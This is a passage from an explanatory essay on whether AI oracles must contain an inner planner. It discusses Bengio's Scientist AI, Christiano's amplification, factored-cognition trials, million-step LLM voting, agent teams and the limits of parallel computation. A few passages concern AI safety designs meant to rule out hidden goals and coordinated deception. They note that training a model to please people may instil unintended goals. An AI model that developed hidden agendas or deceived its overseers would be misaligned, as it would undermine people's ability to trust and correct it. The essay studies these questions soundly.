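The main difficulty seems to be finding the method. Models trained on five-step lines could go on to solve eight-step ones, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never got beyond guessing. Their only feedback was whether the final answer was right, so a nearly complete method earned no reward. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks learned at least 15 steps in one pass because their training included easy puzzles as well as hard ones. A network can therefore learn quite a long procedure if someone can arrange the lessons in order.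 That is hard to do when an oracle faces a new kind of problem, because nobody knows the procedure yet.

Models' ability to solve problems in a single pass is still growing. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated the length of maths problem that a model solves half the time with no written reasoning. Length here means the time a typical contestant in a demanding American school maths competition takes to solve the problem. It was about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and had been doubling roughly every nine months. At that rate it would reach four hours around the middle of 2030. The estimate depends on human times that Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 guess, and a steady trend in contest problems may not carry over to research. But the trend fits Shah's picture of heuristics that deepen gradually better than a picture in which they stop improving.

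The same figures count against the view that learned knowledge alone will soon answer the most valuable questions in one pass, because people take far longer to produce a proof or a battery design than to solve a contest problem.

### An oracle trained to predict

The Scientist AI is a current proposal for an oracle that relies on learned inference. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors set it out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has two parts. A world model takes observations and generates theories that could explain them, with a probability for each. An inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. For a statement y, a question x, observations D and possible theories T, standard probability theory gives the ideal answer:

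P(y | x, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) × P(y | x, T)

Each theory makes a prediction, which is weighted by how well the observations support the theory. Each question has one correct probability, so the machine has little freedom to choose an answer that serves its own purposes. It keeps nothing between questions, and the system as a whole has no lasting goals.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the design, contrasts this with current assistants. LawZero argues that training a model to please people teaches it to care about the consequences of what it says, which can give it unintended goals. LawZero also holds that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world turns out. Yudkowsky disputes this claim with his example of the red and blue cars.

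Even with this separation, good theories must be found among a vast number of bad ones, and much of that search happens while the world model is being trained. As with Hex, training can do this well only where the system has had enough good examples to learn from.

Planning experiments, which Yudkowsky thought would bring the planner back, is a harder test for the Scientist AI. Its probabilities do allow a simple method. Suppose it considers the two explanations for the failing battery, bad liquid and a cracked electrode, equally likely. An engineer lists some experiments and asks the oracle how likely each result would be under each explanation. A short program then works out how much each experiment should reduce the uncertainty:

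expected gain = H(result) − average of H(result | explanation)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If heating the battery lowers its capacity with 90% probability under both explanations, the gain is zero. If replacing the liquid restores the capacity with 90% probability under the first explanation and 10% under the second, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The oracle only makes the predictions, and the engineer can inspect the formula that determines the choice. In the search for the overheating current, the same rule always picks the middle of the list.

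Scoring experiments one step at a time avoids writing out billions of possible experiments, but it undervalues steps that only become useful later. Searching for an animal with thick nerve fibres would have scored almost nothing as an experiment on how nerves fire, though Hodgkin and Huxley's work depended on such an animal. Somebody also has to think of the experiments to score. An engineer who wants the oracle to help find these early steps or think of experiments is asking for something much closer to a plan.

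Bengio and 15 co-authors (2026) develop the mathematical case for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception, and their guarantees cover misalignment and agency that arise within the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the Predictor as a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio and his co-authors state that none of this stops people from using the Predictor as part of an agentic system. A laboratory where a program obtained predictions, chose the experiment with the highest score and sent it to a robot would be such a system, even if the Predictor had no goals.

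## The view that the chain of steps can be supplied from outside

In an automated laboratory of this kind, the work can take hundreds of dependent steps while the Predictor answers only one small question at a time. Some people think arrangements like this could handle most valuable questions. They reject the fifth premise of the argument for an inner planner, that the system giving the answer has to do all the work itself. In their view, people and ordinary software could ask a long series of small questions, test the answers and fit them together.

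### A person who asks the next question

The simplest way to supply the steps from outside is for a person to ask follow-up questions, which needs no new technology. An engineer whose battery swells asks an oracle which reactions release gas inside the cell, and it lists several. She tests the gas, finds it is mostly carbon dioxide, and asks which of those reactions would produce it. Then she asks what would stop that reaction without slowing the charging. She couldn't have asked this last question at the start, because it depended on the earlier answers and on what the gas was. Each exchange makes the chain longer, however shallow the oracle's own computation is.

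Supplying the steps from outside is slow when a person does it. If a mathematician spends 20 minutes on each of 300 intermediate results, reading the oracle's answer and working out what to ask next, the proof takes her 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. A program that passed each accepted result back to the oracle and took ten seconds per step would finish in 50 minutes.

But the mathematician sees the whole chain, so at step 200 she may remember something from step 12 that suggests a better route, which a program following a fixed procedure would miss. The method stops working when she no longer understands the answers, as Gillen and Barnett warned.

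### Checking between steps

The longer a chain is, the more likely it is to contain an error. Suppose an oracle gets each of 300 steps right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. The whole chain will be right about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Someone who can test only the finished chain will need about 20 attempts on average, or some 6,000 steps. If they can instead test each step as it arrives, and ask again when it fails, they will need about 303 steps.

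The oracle is equally reliable in both cases, so the difference comes from the checker. A checker also makes outside search possible, since a program can request ten versions of a step and keep one that passes. In mathematics, a proof assistant can test each version in very little time, but a battery test may take weeks.

### Splitting a question into smaller ones

A person can also break a question into parts and give them to different workers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano based a proposal for training AI systems on this idea. A person starts with a weak AI assistant. When she gets a hard question, she splits it up, gives the pieces to several copies of the assistant, and combines their answers. Christiano called this amplification, because the person and the copies together can answer harder questions than either could alone. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate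 the group's answers, a step called distillation, and repeat the process with copies of the new assistant.

Suppose the person always asks four sub-questions. In the first round, four weak assistants help her. In the second, each assistant has learned to answer like a person with four helpers of her own. By the tenth round she is in effect at the top of a tree of questions with ten levels below her, although she still consults only four copies of the assistant.

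In 2016 Christiano described an ideal version of this process. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called the arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Distillation moves some of the chain back inside the oracle. The new assistant has to produce by itself an answer that took a group several steps, so it can match the group only where learned heuristics can replace those steps. An oracle's owner can therefore either distill the tree, which is fast but loses some of the reasoning, or run the full tree each time, which keeps the chain outside. Christiano offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a model of distillation, which works much like AlphaZero's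 training.

The nonprofit research lab Ought studied the splitting itself, under the name factored cognition. Ought (2018) described the aim as breaking the thinking behind a difficult question into small pieces that need almost no context, so that people who don't know the big picture can supervise them. For example, a worker given an integral to solve wouldn't need to know that it came from a physics problem, whereas the people who design a car's brakes in an ordinary company know that they are working on a car.

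Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, started instead from how people already used AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that highly capable AI could consist of many services, each doing one bounded task with limited time and resources, and that nobody would need to build a single general agent. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could expand to cover whatever people wanted done.

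For the battery, one service might propose recipes for the liquid, another predict how each recipe would behave, and a third estimate what it would cost to make. Engineers would compare the results and decide what to build. The service that proposes recipes might search very hard, but only for recipes that meet a written specification, and it would stop after delivering a list. Under Drexler's proposal, then, a service can search, but no system has to search over the whole project on its own behalf.

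### How long the outside chain gets

Splitting a question always adds work, but how much it adds to the serial depth varies enormously. Take a tree in which every question has 4 sub-questions and there are 10 levels below the top. The number of calls to the oracle is

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = (4¹¹ − 1)/3 = 1,398,101

If the four sub-questions under each question don't depend on one another, the oracle's owner can ask them all at once. The longest chain is then the 11 calls from the top question to one at the bottom, and the answers come back up through the same 11. If each call takes ten seconds in total, down and back up, the whole tree takes under two minutes. This would require more than a million simultaneous calls for the bottom level alone. With p = 10,000 calls at a time, the rule work/p + depth gives about 151 turns, or 25 minutes.

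Often one sub-question can't be answered until another has been. In designing a battery that lasts ten years, for example, the right liquid depends on the electrodes, and the right casing depends on how much gas the liquid and electrodes produce together. Predicting whether a given battery will last ten years in a car is different, because that question splits fairly cleanly into questions about heat, vibration, charging habits and the ageing of the materials.

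Suppose the four sub-questions have to go in r rounds, one after another, at every level of the tree. A tree with h levels below the top then has depth

D(h) = 1 + r × D(h − 1), with D(0) = 1

since each question takes one call itself and has to wait for r chains of the length below it.

| Rounds per question | Longest chain of calls | Time at 10 seconds a call, with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|
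| 1 (all four at once) | 11 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 2,047 | 5.7 hours |
| 3 | 88,573 | 10 days |
| 4 (strictly in order) | 1,398,101 | 162 days |

Every row has the same total work. In the last row, the chain includes every call in the tree, so a million copies of the oracle would finish no sooner than one. Most real questions probably fall in the middle, where only some sub-questions can be answered at the same time.

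Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, measured depth and breadth for thousands of questions that an AI system answers by looking things up. One example is "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" The system has to find Instagram's parent, look up its number of employees, look up Google's, and compare the two. The longest chain has three of these four steps, so the breadth, or average number of steps per link of the chain, is 4/3.

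Depth and breadth both made questions harder. On one set of 929 questions, GPT-5-mini's odds of a right answer fell by about 39% for each standard deviation of extra depth, and by about 37% for each standard deviation of extra breadth.

Otani and colleagues also compared two ways of running the lookups. In one, the model chose each lookup after receiving the result of the previous one. In the other, it planned the whole sequence beforehand and revised the plan only if a lookup failed. Across four models, the two methods were about equally accurate, and planning beforehand usually used a third to half as many tokens. Choosing one step at a time was sometimes less accurate. On one dataset, Gemini 3 Flash scored 85% with a plan but 69% one step at a time, partly because it kept repeating failed lookups. Occasionally choosing one step at a time was more accurate, and it gained the open model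 Qwen3 ten percentage points on questions about Wikipedia articles.

A chain can therefore be long without anyone having to rethink it at every step. But these questions have a known structure. Otani and colleagues thought that choosing step by step might still be better for exploratory work, which includes most research.

### Whether insight survives being passed along

The strategy of using many small workers works only if they can build on each other's understanding. Yudkowsky doubted this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He pictured a large bureaucracy of people who each live for one day and pass messages to one another, with nobody understanding the whole problem.

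Yudkowsky then asked how a series of workers, each of whom knows arithmetic and is clever enough to learn algebra by the end of the day, could invent Hessian-free optimization. This method trains neural networks by taking account of how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the enormous table of second derivatives that describes it. He admitted that the method was out of date, but chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for engineering. People can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he thought Hessian-free optimization required a real understanding of calculus, which no worker would have time to acquire.

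He conceded that the workers could succeed by mechanically following the instructions of an intelligent program, as someone who knows no Chinese could follow rules for replying in Chinese. But the workers wouldn't understand what the program was doing, so their good sense couldn't guide it.

Christiano replied to each of Yudkowsky's points. He agreed that the difficulties were real, but thought they reflected a disagreement about how far people can break thinking into parts, which he wanted to settle with experiments on simple tasks. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that AlphaGo improves because the rules of Go determine who won, while a bureaucracy can judge whether it is improving only by its own opinions. Christiano accepted that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as she liked. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected that even people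 who each had little time would eventually converge on good enough answers.

In the comments, a defender of the proposal asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. The sceptic thought they probably could, but he doubted that 10 million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though they would have about 1.7 million hours in total to her 40. He expected a newcomer to need a day or two to learn what earlier workers had found, which would leave time to add something in a week but not in ten minutes. If he is right, adding workers doesn't help when each has less time than it takes to catch up.

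The defender answered that nobody has to learn everything. One worker could keep track of one part of a theory and another worker the rest, and a third could ask each of them about the relevant part. Guessing could replace flashes of insight, with many workers proposing ideas and others testing them. He claimed that people can divide up any knowledge they can write down formally, and that intuition mainly lets one person reach the same conclusions faster.

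He conceded one exception, for skills that a scientist learned from years of practice and can't put into words. Short-lived workers can't extract such a skill by asking her small questions, so they would have to learn it again from the evidence.

Another commenter doubted that knowledge could always be divided this way. In many searches, choosing the next step depends on the full record of what has been explored and how each place was evaluated. If that record is too long for one worker to read and nobody can summarise it well, each new worker spends her time reading. The defender asked for an example of scientific understanding that people couldn't divide up. Neither side had a decisive one, and the discussion turned to experiments.

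### Early trials with people

*Solving math problems by relay* describes a trial of factored cognition that ran from September to November 2018, in which volunteers worked on programming problems in relay. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The time limit was short because Christiano's training method needs many examples of what people do, and ten-minute samples are far easier to collect than ten-year ones. The relay teams solved some of the problems but were less efficient than one person working alone.

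One player later described opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. This player made the most progress when the notes named a job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test of whether a number is prime. In at least one document, the players realized on their own that they should spend some turns only tidying the notes.

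These accounts fit both sides of the 2018 argument. Catching up used up the players' time, as the sceptic expected, but separating out a clean sub-problem solved this, as the defender expected. One organiser thought the trial settled little, since the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the result.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reported that the organization had shifted from breaking up tasks to breaking up the evaluation of experts' work. In a trial the following year, participants judged short arguments about film reviews, each seeing only one step of an argument. They could spot some bad arguments, but they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, even in arguments of one to five steps.

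The defender who had argued for dividing up knowledge had also hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, someone asked in the same thread whether they had appeared and was told that they had not, and that progress had been reasonable but much slower than hoped. None of these trials used workers that anyone could copy by the million.

### A million steps without an error

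Language models can be copied in this way. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used them on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With D discs this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, language models writing out a full solution usually succeeded with five or six discs and almost never with many more.

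Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate request for each move. Each request gave the model the current arrangement, the previous move and a short strategy. The model replied with one move and the resulting arrangement, which a program passed on to the next request.

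The program also held a vote on each move. It kept asking for answers until one of them led every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p, and its errors all take the same wrong form, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of a perfect run is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. With p = 0.999, roughly what the model achieved, a run without voting has essentially no chance. A required lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. A model that makes ten times as many errors needs a lead of only four to get 98.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the length of the chain, so even very long chains need few extra votes.

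Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, and the program solved the puzzle without an error.

Voting is cheap only because each request is so small. Two answers of a thousand moves each will rarely agree on every move, so the program would have to collect a huge number of answers before any one built up a lead. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that a model that gets 99% of moves right would cost more than 15,000 times as much on this puzzle if it made 1,000 moves per request.

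Voting also requires attempts to go wrong in different ways, because it will confirm a mistake that most of them share. The program threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from confused reasoning that recurred across attempts. One move still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed for that move, the model had read a list from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disc of a stack for the top one.

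The experiment is good evidence that outside software can maintain a very long chain of steps, but much weaker evidence that it can find one. Every request included the strategy, which was to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise on every other turn and, on the turns between, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested how well a known plan could be carried out and left what they called insight to later work. They also left open whether some important problems can't be broken into steps this small.

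The puzzle doesn't even require a chain of a million steps. The method is sequential, but each move can be calculated from its step number alone. The number of the disc that moves at step n is one plus the number of times 2 divides n. At step 500,000 it is disc 6, because 2 divides 500,000 five times. A similar rule gives the pegs. A million workers could therefore each calculate one move without waiting for the others.

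In a small further trial, Meyerson and colleagues had the model do the splitting too. In separate requests, the model proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, voted on the proposals, solved the pieces, and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of the products of six-digit numbers. This is closer to what Christiano had in mind, although textbooks already explain how to split up a multiplication.

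### Teams against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a broader comparison on work that people might want done. They gave six sets of tasks to single agents and to four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that debated, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All agents had the same tools and instructions, and each team had the same total number of turns as a single agent.

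| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One can read a company's filings while another reads the news about it, and a coordinator can combine their findings. In Minecraft, a video game in which players make objects from raw materials, each step uses what the last one produced. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to craft the wall, though only the crafting job was necessary. The worst kind of team, in which the agents worked separately,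 succeeded 17% of the time.

Kim and colleagues concluded that dependence between steps matters more than overall difficulty in determining whether teams of agents help. The financial and Minecraft tasks were almost equally complex by their measure, yet teams nearly doubled the score on the financial tasks and cut it sharply on the Minecraft ones. They also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Stronger models may therefore gain less from teams on tasks like these.

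The Minecraft result modestly supports Yudkowsky's side. A single agent keeps one continuous record of everything it has tried, while a team loses information when its members compress what they know into messages. But the crafting jobs took only a few steps, and each team member had fewer turns than the single agent. The teams may have failed because they spent a small budget on messages, so the result is weak evidence about how they would manage a project of thousands of steps with a much larger budget. Meyerson and colleagues' chain was strictly sequential and succeeded because a program passed on everything the next worker needed in a few lines. Whether a real project could work the same way depends mainly on whether such a short summary exists.

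*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that a single agent that switches between sets of written instructions, called skills, can come close to the results of a team of agents with far fewer tokens and less delay. Beyond a certain number of skills, however, the agent starts to choose the wrong ones, mainly because some are easy to confuse with others. Arranging the skills in a hierarchy, so that the agent picks a category first, reduces the problem.

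A large collection of Drexler's services would face the same difficulty. Something has to choose a service at each step and decide what to ask it. A few lines of code can do this for the Towers of Hanoi, but when developing a new battery, engineers have to do it themselves or hand it to a model. That model is then planning the project, even though every service it calls does only a bounded task.

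## Whether hard questions are sequential questions

An engineer, program or model directing a battery project has to search through many possibilities and also carry out steps that depend on earlier ones. The argument for an inner planner relies on both, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other.

Opening a bicycle lock with four dials takes a lot of search, but almost none of it has to be sequential, because 10,000 people with identical locks could each try one code at the same time.

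Rule 110 is the opposite. It colours each square in a row black or white based on the row above. A square is black if the square directly above it or the one above and to the right is black, unless all three squares above it (left, middle and right) are black. Anyone who wants row 1,000 can work down from row 1 without making a choice, but they have to finish each row before starting the next.

| | Short chain of steps | Long chain of steps |
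|---|---|---|
| Little or no search | Looking up the melting point of lithium | Working out row 1,000 of Rule 110 |
| A lot of search | Opening the bicycle lock | Developing a battery, if each test decides which test is worth running next |

### Problems that extra processors may not speed up

Complexity theorists count a problem as quickly solvable in parallel if, for an input of size n, it can be solved with a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. The class of these problems is called NC, though Liu and colleagues call it TC. For a million items, log₂ n is about 20, so a method that takes (log n)² steps would finish in about 400.

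Some chains that look sequential belong to this class. One is a letter carrier's trail of forwarding addresses, if someone with a phone sits in every house. In the first round, everyone calls the house on their own forwarding slip and copies down the address on the slip there, which is two moves ahead. In the next round, they call the house at that new address and copy down the address found there in the first round, which is four moves ahead. After ten rounds they know the address 1,024 moves ahead, which is enough for a trail of 1,000 houses.

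The trick works because two moves fit on one slip, but combining steps of Rule 110 takes a much larger table. The colour of a square 16 rows down depends on 33 squares in the starting row, and a table covering every colouring of those squares has about 8.6 billion entries. For 1,000 rows down, the table would have 2²⁰⁰¹ entries. Liu and colleagues add that Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, so a general shortcut for it would be a shortcut for all computation.

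Theorists make this precise with the circuit value problem. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines bits in a simple way. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The problem is to find the circuit's final output, given the circuit and its input bits. One worker can solve it easily by evaluating each gate after the gates it depends on, so a million gates take about a million steps.

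The class P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input size. The circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that it is in P and that an efficient translation can turn every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. Most theorists think no such method exists, which would make P-complete problems inherently sequential, but nobody has proved it.

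The AI proofs of 2026 don't appear to have settled the matter. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, and none separates P from NC. In late November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would show that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved efficiently, but it would leave the question about parallel processors open.

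Using more processors still greatly speeds up evaluating a circuit with wide layers. Theorists consider the general problem sequential because the number of layers can grow in proportion to the number of gates.

### One pass through a network

A single pass through a language model has a much tighter limit. Liu and colleagues draw on earlier proofs about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If the number of layers is fixed, the numbers inside have limited precision and the width grows no faster than a power of the input length, one pass can compute only what constant-depth threshold circuits can, a class called TC⁰. These circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, together with majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. "Constant depth" means that the number of layers of gates doesn't grow with the input.

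Suppose someone shuffles five cards n times, writes down what each shuffle did, and asks for the final order. Any two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, and only 120 are possible. Workers can therefore combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing 1,000 shuffles in ten rounds. This makes the problem efficiently parallel. But longer lists need more rounds (a million shuffles take 20), and a network with a fixed number of layers can't add rounds. It could store the answers in advance, but a table for ten shuffles would need about 6 × 10²⁰ entries. Theorists suspect, again without proof, that the problem lies outside TC⁰.

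Written reasoning removes the limit because a model can write down the order of the cards after each shuffle and start its next pass from there. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer can solve any problem in P if the length of its reasoning can grow polynomially with the input length.

These theorems concern one fixed network and ever longer inputs, so they don't give the chain length at which a particular model fails. Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, looked for that length using short computer programs with forward jumps. A jump may skip lines below it, depending on values the program has calculated, so a reader can't tell whether a line will run without following everything before it. Transformers did well on short chains, but their performance dropped sharply as the chains grew. A one-layer recurrent network, which reads one item at a time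 and updates a memory as it goes, handled much longer chains. Large models also reached a limit on Xu and colleagues' train-line puzzle, at five to seven steps.

Running a network many times doesn't always add depth, either. Diffusion models, which most image generators use, start from noise and clean it up over many passes. Liu and colleagues proved that if each pass is in TC⁰ and the output has a fixed size, the whole process stays in TC⁰ even with unlimited passes. The output converges so quickly that a fixed number of passes gets close enough.

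### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues also claim that more parallel computing alone won't solve many problems people care about, because those problems are inherently sequential. They call this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. They list predicting systems like Rule 110, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, choosing a series of actions, and answering mathematical questions.

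A computer can be designed out of billiard balls, with collisions carrying out the logic, so a general shortcut for predicting collisions would be a shortcut for every kind of computation. For some specially constructed decision problems involving a series of actions, even approximately optimal behaviour has been proved to be inherently sequential, on the usual assumption that P and NC differ.

Liu and colleagues begin their case for mathematics with school word problems. A solver can draw such a problem as a diagram in which each quantity depends on others, then work through it in order. This resembles a version of the circuit value problem that uses arithmetic instead of logic gates and is also P-complete. They infer that answering mathematical questions is probably sequential, and that this likely extends to competition problems, where finding the right approach is also hard.

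The resemblance isn't enough to show this. Multiplying a number by 3 and adding 5, then multiplying by 2 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 6 and adding 11, which is one step of the same kind. A thousand such steps could be combined in ten rounds, as the shuffles were. In general, calculations can be parallelized efficiently when each intermediate result feeds only one later step, and many school problems are like that. The cases that are hard to parallelize reuse their results, for example by squaring a number and then squaring the answer. Finding an approach to a competition problem is also a search, so its difficulty is separate from the length of the solution.

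Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits on their claim. It depends on the unproved assumption that P contains problems outside NC. It concerns a problem's worst cases, and a parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be much easier to compute in parallel than an exact one. For example, predicting where each molecule of gas in a box will be in a minute requires following an enormous number of collisions, but an engineer can calculate the pressure from the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas.

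The last limit is that for problems harder than those in P, which can include finding a proof, the total amount of work matters more than the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

### Thirty steps with ten choices each

Suppose a theorem has a proof 30 steps long, with ten plausible moves at each step. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences. A learned heuristic that narrows each step to two moves, always including the right one, leaves 2³⁰, or about 10⁹. The table shows how long an exhaustive search would take a computer that generates and checks a billion complete candidates a second.

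| Moves left at each step | Candidates | One computer | A million computers | Steps in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 32 trillion years | 32 million years | 30 |
| 5 | 9 × 10²⁰ | 30,000 years | 11 days | 30 |
| 2 | 10⁹ | 1 second | Almost no time | 30 |

A million computers make the search a million times faster. Cutting the choices per step from ten to five makes it about a billion times faster, because the saving compounds over all 30 steps. The proof is the same length in every row.

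Searching in parallel works well here because the computers don't need to communicate. It can even avoid working through the chain one step at a time, because separate processors can check every line of a complete candidate at once, each testing whether its line follows from the lines it cites. But the number of processors needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain, as it does with the number of blanks in the hard Sudoku.

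Searching one step at a time helps in a different way, because testing a step can rule out everything that would have followed from it. If a checker could tell after each step whether it was the right one, the search would need at most 10 × 30 = 300 tests, and the first ten would eliminate nine tenths of the 10³⁰ sequences. That saving is far larger than adding computers can provide, but no such checker exists for new theorems. A proof assistant can confirm that a step is valid, much as one can confirm that a chess move is legal, but a searcher has to rely on a heuristic to judge whether the step leads toward the theorem.

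Fortnow explains in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that if P equalled NP, people could efficiently prove any theorem with a reasonably short formal proof. He recalls an old joke that whoever proved P = NP would win all seven Millennium Prizes by using the result to solve the other six problems. Most theorists think P and NP differ, in which case no efficient method finds every such proof. It would still be an open question how well heuristics do on the theorems people want to prove.

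Beliefs about how long a search must take can turn out to be wrong. In 3-SAT, a basic search problem, the task is to find yes-or-no settings for n switches that satisfy a list of rules, each requiring at least one of three named settings. The exponential time hypothesis held that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Many other results in the field depended on it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI disproved it in October with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c above zero.

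The algorithm won't make searches faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the algorithm's settings that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the rules they must satisfy). No computer's memory could hold an input that large.

### One long chain against many short ones

An oracle's owner often has to choose between letting a model reason at length once and letting it reason briefly many times. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice with a map puzzle. The map shows two separate road networks of the same shape. The model gets a starting town and two destinations, and has to say which one can be reached from the start. Random guessing is right half the time.

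They proved that a transformer can always solve the puzzle if the length of its reasoning can grow as a power of the number of towns. If each chain of reasoning has a fixed length, a majority vote among any feasible number of chains does barely better than guessing. This is because a short chain adds only a fixed amount of depth and a majority gate can count the votes in one step, so the chains and the vote together still form a constant-depth threshold circuit. The proof assumes that such circuits can't solve everything that a computer with a very small memory can, which is also widely believed but unproven.

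Mirtaheri and colleagues' second result quantifies the disadvantage, using a simplified model of reasoning in which an explorer can look only at towns next to the ones it has already visited. The road forks at each of d junctions into a short way of length l and a long way of length 2l, which rejoin at the next junction. When there are many junctions, a chain somewhat longer than 2ld steps almost always succeeds. A chain somewhat shorter than 1.5ld can finish only by being lucky at a large share of the junctions, so its chance of doing better than a guess shrinks exponentially as d grows, and the number of chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially.

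Experiments with very small transformers agreed with this. Their maps also had dead ends, and a walker choosing at random has a chance of

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

of taking the shortest route, where d is the depth of the map. At a depth of 5 this is 1 in 768, and at a depth of 10 it would be 1 in 786,432. Models that had learned to write only the shortest route matched these odds and found no valid route at a depth of 5. Models that had learned to write out a full exploration, wrong turns included, got every map right.

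Mirtaheri and colleagues then retrained a model that had learned to write routes without wrong turns, using its own correct answers over several rounds. On maps of depth 3, its rate of valid routes rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds. Its reasoning got longer, and it began to back out of wrong turns, which its original training examples never did. This gives some support to people who expect a planner inside the oracle, because training that rewarded only successful answers produced a written search even in a tiny network.

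The puzzle doesn't show that the search has to happen in one long answer, though. Finding out which towns connect is an efficiently parallel problem, and people in every town could solve it with the telephone trick. Many short chains fail because each one starts from the beginning and can't use what the others found. A program that kept a shared list of explored roads and gave each short call the next unexplored one would avoid this problem. The steps would still happen in order, but the program would keep track of progress between calls.

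Language models show a similar advantage for longer reasoning on ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues reproduce data from Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, who compared longer reasoning with majority voting among shorter answers, using the same total number of tokens. Longer reasoning did consistently better on four sets of mathematics problems, from school competitions to olympiads. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, another group found that accuracy kept rising with longer reasoning until the model reached its length limit, while accuracy with voting levelled off.

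Longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy, however. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several answers by the same model to the same question. Picking the answer with the shortest reasoning raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over picking one at random, and picking the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the tests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several hard competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose and then fell as its reasoning got longer.

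The two sets of findings are compatible. When answers to the same question are compared, the longer ones may mostly be attempts that went wrong, but limiting how long the model can reason could still hurt. The tests at equal budgets varied how much reasoning the model could do. Mirtaheri and colleagues warn that their result covers only one kind of puzzle. They expect the best approach to mix long chains with parallel attempts, because lengthening a chain brings smaller gains once it is long enough.

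### A long calculation that nobody needs
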